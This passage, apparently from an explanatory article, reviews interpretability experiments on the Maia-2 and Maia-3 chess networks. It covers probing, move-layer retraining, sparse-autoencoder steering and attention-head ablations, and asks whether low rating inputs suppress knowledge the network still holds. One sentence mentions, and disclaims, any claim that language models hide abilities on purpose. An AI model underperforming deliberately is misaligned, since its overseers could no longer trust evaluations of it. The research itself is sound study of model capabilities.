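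In this example, the probe for the top rating would be about 95% accurate on the lowest-rating activations, because its cutoff is too high for the weaker signal. The probe for the lowest rating would be 99.7% accurate on the top-rating activations. The actual transfer results show a much smaller gap in the same direction, which a slight rotation of the concept's direction could also explain. Measuring the average distance along one fixed direction between positions with and without a concept would show whether low ratings weaken the signal.

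This possibility falls between the two hypotheses. The network would still encode the knowledge, but more weakly, and the unchanged move layer would respond less to it.

Comparing steady probes with sharply changing moves also exaggerates the contrast, because best-move accuracy counts only the model's first choice. In the checkmate puzzle, the increase in probability from 0.22 to 0.45 is a rise of only 1.07 in log-odds. When two moves are close, a modest shift can change the first choice. In a dataset made up entirely of positions where the first choice changes, small internal differences can look like large changes in skill.

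### Judgments that do vary with the rating

Two years earlier, Tang and colleagues had found that some concepts were easier to read from Maia-2 at higher ratings. Their probe results could not vary with the rating just before the attention blocks. After the blocks, probes became more accurate as the rating rose, both for Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position and for its scores of how well White's pieces are placed.

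The rating made no visible difference for simpler facts, such as whether a player has two bishops or can capture the opponent's queen. The newer study's 172 concepts include these facts but not the evaluations, where the rating had made a difference. The two studies agree where they overlap. According to CSSLab's *Maia-2*, the code page of the Toronto group behind both studies, the newer probing extends the 2024 analysis and does not reproduce all of it exactly.

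The evaluation probes were also less accurate after the attention blocks than before them. Information about who is winning therefore reaches the blocks intact, but the blocks make it harder for a linear probe to read. For this kind of judgment, a low rating seems to make the information even harder to read near the output. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model may be adjusting for human players' imperfections.

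Maia-2 also predicts the result of the game from its final activations, which could produce such a reduction even if the network assessed the board equally well at every rating. An advantage should decide games between strong players more reliably than games between beginners, so an accurate predictor should give the evaluation more weight at high ratings. This would make the evaluation clearer in the final activations at those ratings. Training a version of Maia-2 without the result prediction and repeating the probes could test this explanation.

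*Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* examines other networks, which imitate human play at various skill levels, and reports that many concepts become easier to read from the networks as the imitated level rises. Simple concepts are clearest in early layers, and complex ones emerge in later layers.

This is consistent with the results for Maia-2 if each level has its own network, as in the original Maia. A network trained only on beginners' games gains less accuracy from detecting what experts notice. Maia-2 predicts both beginners' and experts' moves with the same weights, so its convolutional network must detect what experts notice even when the user has asked for a beginner.

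### Retraining only the move layer

Jiao and colleagues next tested whether the low-rating activations contain enough information to find the best move. They froze everything except the move layer, which holds 8.2% of the model's parameters, and retrained that layer to output the best move at every skill level. A linear layer can only recombine the numbers it receives, so any improvement must come from information already in z.

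They trained a separate move layer for each of the 71 concepts that had at least 500 suitable positions. A position was suitable if the concept was present, the best move dealt with it, and the lowest-rating move was a blunder that did not. The table shows the share of new positions in which the model chose the best move, averaged over the concepts. The middle two columns come from a steering experiment described below.

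| Rating | Original model | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Move layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Retraining brought the lowest band almost up to the level of the highest, and the average transition point fell from 4.24 to 1.32. At the skill conditions where the original model had been wrong, the share of blunders dropped from 52.5% to 8.0%. The share of moves that failed to deal with the relevant concept fell from 93.7% to 4.1%.

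To test whether the retrained layers had learned special corrections for low-rating activations, Jiao and colleagues trained another set using only activations from the top skill condition. These layers chose the best move 80.0% of the time in the lowest band and stayed within 2.9 points of the first set in every band. Training on top-rating activations alone therefore produces layers that also work on low-rating ones, which is further evidence that the two kinds of activations are similar.

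Jiao and colleagues also applied each retrained layer to positions selected for other concepts. Most of the benefit disappeared, and from the 1200–1399 band upwards these layers did worse on average than the original model. They conclude that retraining taught each layer to act on its own concept and did not make the model a stronger player in general.

A simpler explanation also fits this pattern. For example, one concept is that an opponent's piece on e5 has more attackers than defenders. In every position selected for this concept, the best move deals with that piece, typically by capturing it, and the original low-rating move does not. A layer could do well by using its constant terms to raise the logits of all moves that end on e5. It would not need to use z, because the researchers selected only positions where the player should act on e5. Such a layer would fail on positions selected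 for other squares, just as the retrained layers did. It would also work at every rating after training at only one.

The original activations would still have to supply the rest, such as which pieces can legally reach e5 and which capture is better. So the 82.8% shows that low-rating activations support the best move once something else indicates what the move should address. It may overstate how much they reveal without that hint.

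Two controls would distinguish between these explanations. One would retrain only the constant terms and leave the weights applied to z unchanged. The other would train a single move layer on all 71 concepts together, so that the layer had to use z to identify which threat mattered. If this single layer also reached about 80% in the lowest band, the case for retained knowledge would be much stronger.

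### Amplifying what the network has already detected

For the steering experiment, Jiao and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of the second block's MLP, which gave a dictionary of 16,384 features. For each concept, they ranked the features by how well their activity distinguished positions with the concept from those without it. While the model chose a move, they multiplied the activity of up to 20 of the top-ranked features by a factor between 2 and 20 and left the move layer alone.

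In the lowest band, this raised best-move accuracy from 14.4% to 42.7%. Amplifying randomly chosen features, with the same search for good settings, raised it only to 16.3%, so the choice of features clearly matters. The gain is also consistent with the idea that low ratings weaken a concept's signal, since the intervention strengthens that signal directly.

The shortcut that may explain the retrained layers is less likely to explain this result, because multiplying a feature that is at zero leaves it at zero, so the boost depends on what the network has detected in the position. But the researchers chose which concept to amplify, and they tested it only in positions where acting on that concept was right. It would be useful to also test positions where a piece is under threat but the best move ignores the threat. If amplification made the model rescue the piece anyway, that would suggest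 that amplifying the features pushes the model towards a type of move rather than improving its judgment.

Amplification raised the probes' average accuracy by only 0.86 points. This small change and the retraining results support the claim that Maia-2 can make better moves from much the same information. Jiao and colleagues conclude that testing a model under one setting can understate its capabilities, but they say their results do not show that language models work the same way or hide abilities deliberately.

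### Tracing the change to the attention blocks

Neither intervention identifies how Maia-2 normally turns a low rating into a blunder. For a fixed position, the logit difference between the best move and the blunder at skill condition e is

D(e) = (w_best − w_blunder) · z(e) + constant

where each w holds the move layer's weights for one move. The weights and the constant are the same at every rating. The change between the lowest and highest conditions is therefore

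D(high) − D(low) = (w_best − w_blunder) · (z(high) − z(low))

In the dataset, D is negative at the lowest rating and positive at the highest. The two ratings must therefore produce activations that differ along the direction the move layer uses to compare these moves. This difference arises in the two attention blocks, because the rating enters only there. Retraining the move layer compensates for the difference afterwards. Jiao and colleagues also note that success at this layer does not imply that the original model adapts its play there.

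If a low rating changes how the model uses its knowledge, it could do so in several ways. The blocks could give less weight to the feature maps that reveal a threat, or they could detect the threat equally well and add a separate push towards moves that beginners often play. Strengthening the threat's features would reverse the cause of the blunder in the first case, but only outweigh it in the second.

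Maia-2's design allows a simpler version of the four-run test outlined for the Ant agent, because a researcher can give each block a different rating. If a high rating in the second block alone restored the best move, then the first block would have kept everything needed for that move, even with a low rating. If restoring the move required a high rating in both blocks, the blocks would depend on each other.

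The researcher could then change the skill term in one attention head at a time. Each block has 16 heads, so each position would need only 32 single-head tests, plus some tests of heads in combination. Comparing the effects on the best move and the blunder would help show whether the skill term weakens a threat signal or adds a preference for a beginner's move.

### A newer model with a different rating input

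Stable concepts would be more surprising in a model that received the rating before it analysed the board. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender et al., 2026) introduced such a model, Maia-3. It has one token for each of the 64 squares and joins the embeddings of both players' ratings to every token at the start. The ratings can therefore influence every layer, and attention heads can both copy rating information and use it to select which squares to attend to. Such a network could in principle skip the search for threats when the rating is low.

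Maia-3 also treats the rating as a continuous quantity. It learns one embedding for a rating of 0 and another for 5000, and mixes them for a rating k:

e(k) = (1 − k/5000) × e_weak + (k/5000) × e_strong

A rating of 1000 gives 80% of the weak embedding and 20% of the strong one, and a rating of 2000 gives 60% and 40%. The embedding changes linearly with the rating, as the return embedding does with the target return in a decision transformer. Researchers could therefore locate switching thresholds more finely than Maia-2's categories allow. A user could also enter 5000, far above any human player's rating, and the model would have to extrapolate, as a decision transformer does with an excessive target return.

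On 884,049 positions from Lichess, the largest Maia-3 model predicted 57.1% of human moves, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2. Part of the advantage comes from giving Maia-3 the seven previous positions. In its smallest version, adding them raised accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%, and the gain was mostly in games between lower-rated players. These positions can show how well the players have been playing, so Maia-3 may infer a skill level from them that conflicts with the rating it is given. Repeating Jiao and colleagues' experiments on Maia-3 would require keeping the earlier positions fixed or leaving them out.

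Monroe and colleagues have found features inside Maia-3 that respond to forks, pins and other patterns, often on the squares involved. They trained the tool that extracts these features on two middle layers of an earlier version of the model. Recording the features' activity on the same board at several ratings would measure how strongly the network represents a tactic, which probe accuracy cannot measure.

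Such features need careful tests before anyone links them to skill, as a study of one attention head shows. David Litman examined the smallest Maia-3 model in three posts, beginning with *When Does a Chess Transformer See a Knight Fork*. He applied the model's final move layer to the activations at each depth, with the rating set at 2700. When a knight move would attack the king and queen at once, its logit usually jumped after the attention step in layer 5 (counting from 0).

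Litman reports in *Fork Around and Find Out Part 2* that removing head 5 in that layer displaced the fork as the model's first choice in 62 of 100 positions. Removing any other head in the layer did so in at most 11. All the tested moves were knight moves, so head 5 may respond to knight moves in general rather than detect forks.

*Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* corrects the interpretation. Removing the head had almost no effect on pawn forks, which are the same tactic with a different piece, but it did affect other knight moves. The logit of good knight moves that created a threat fell by 0.67, while the logit of bad ones that created no threat rose by 0.78. The head therefore seems to raise the logits of purposeful knight moves and lower those of aimless ones, with forks as an extreme case.

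Weaker players presumably make more aimless knight moves, so the rating could plausibly affect this head. Litman has so far studied it only at high ratings. Removing the head at a rating of 1000 would test whether a low rating reduces its influence. If removal changed the logits as much at 1000 as at 2700, the difference in play would have to come from elsewhere in the network. Litman also predicts that tactics will become readable in earlier layers as the rating rises.
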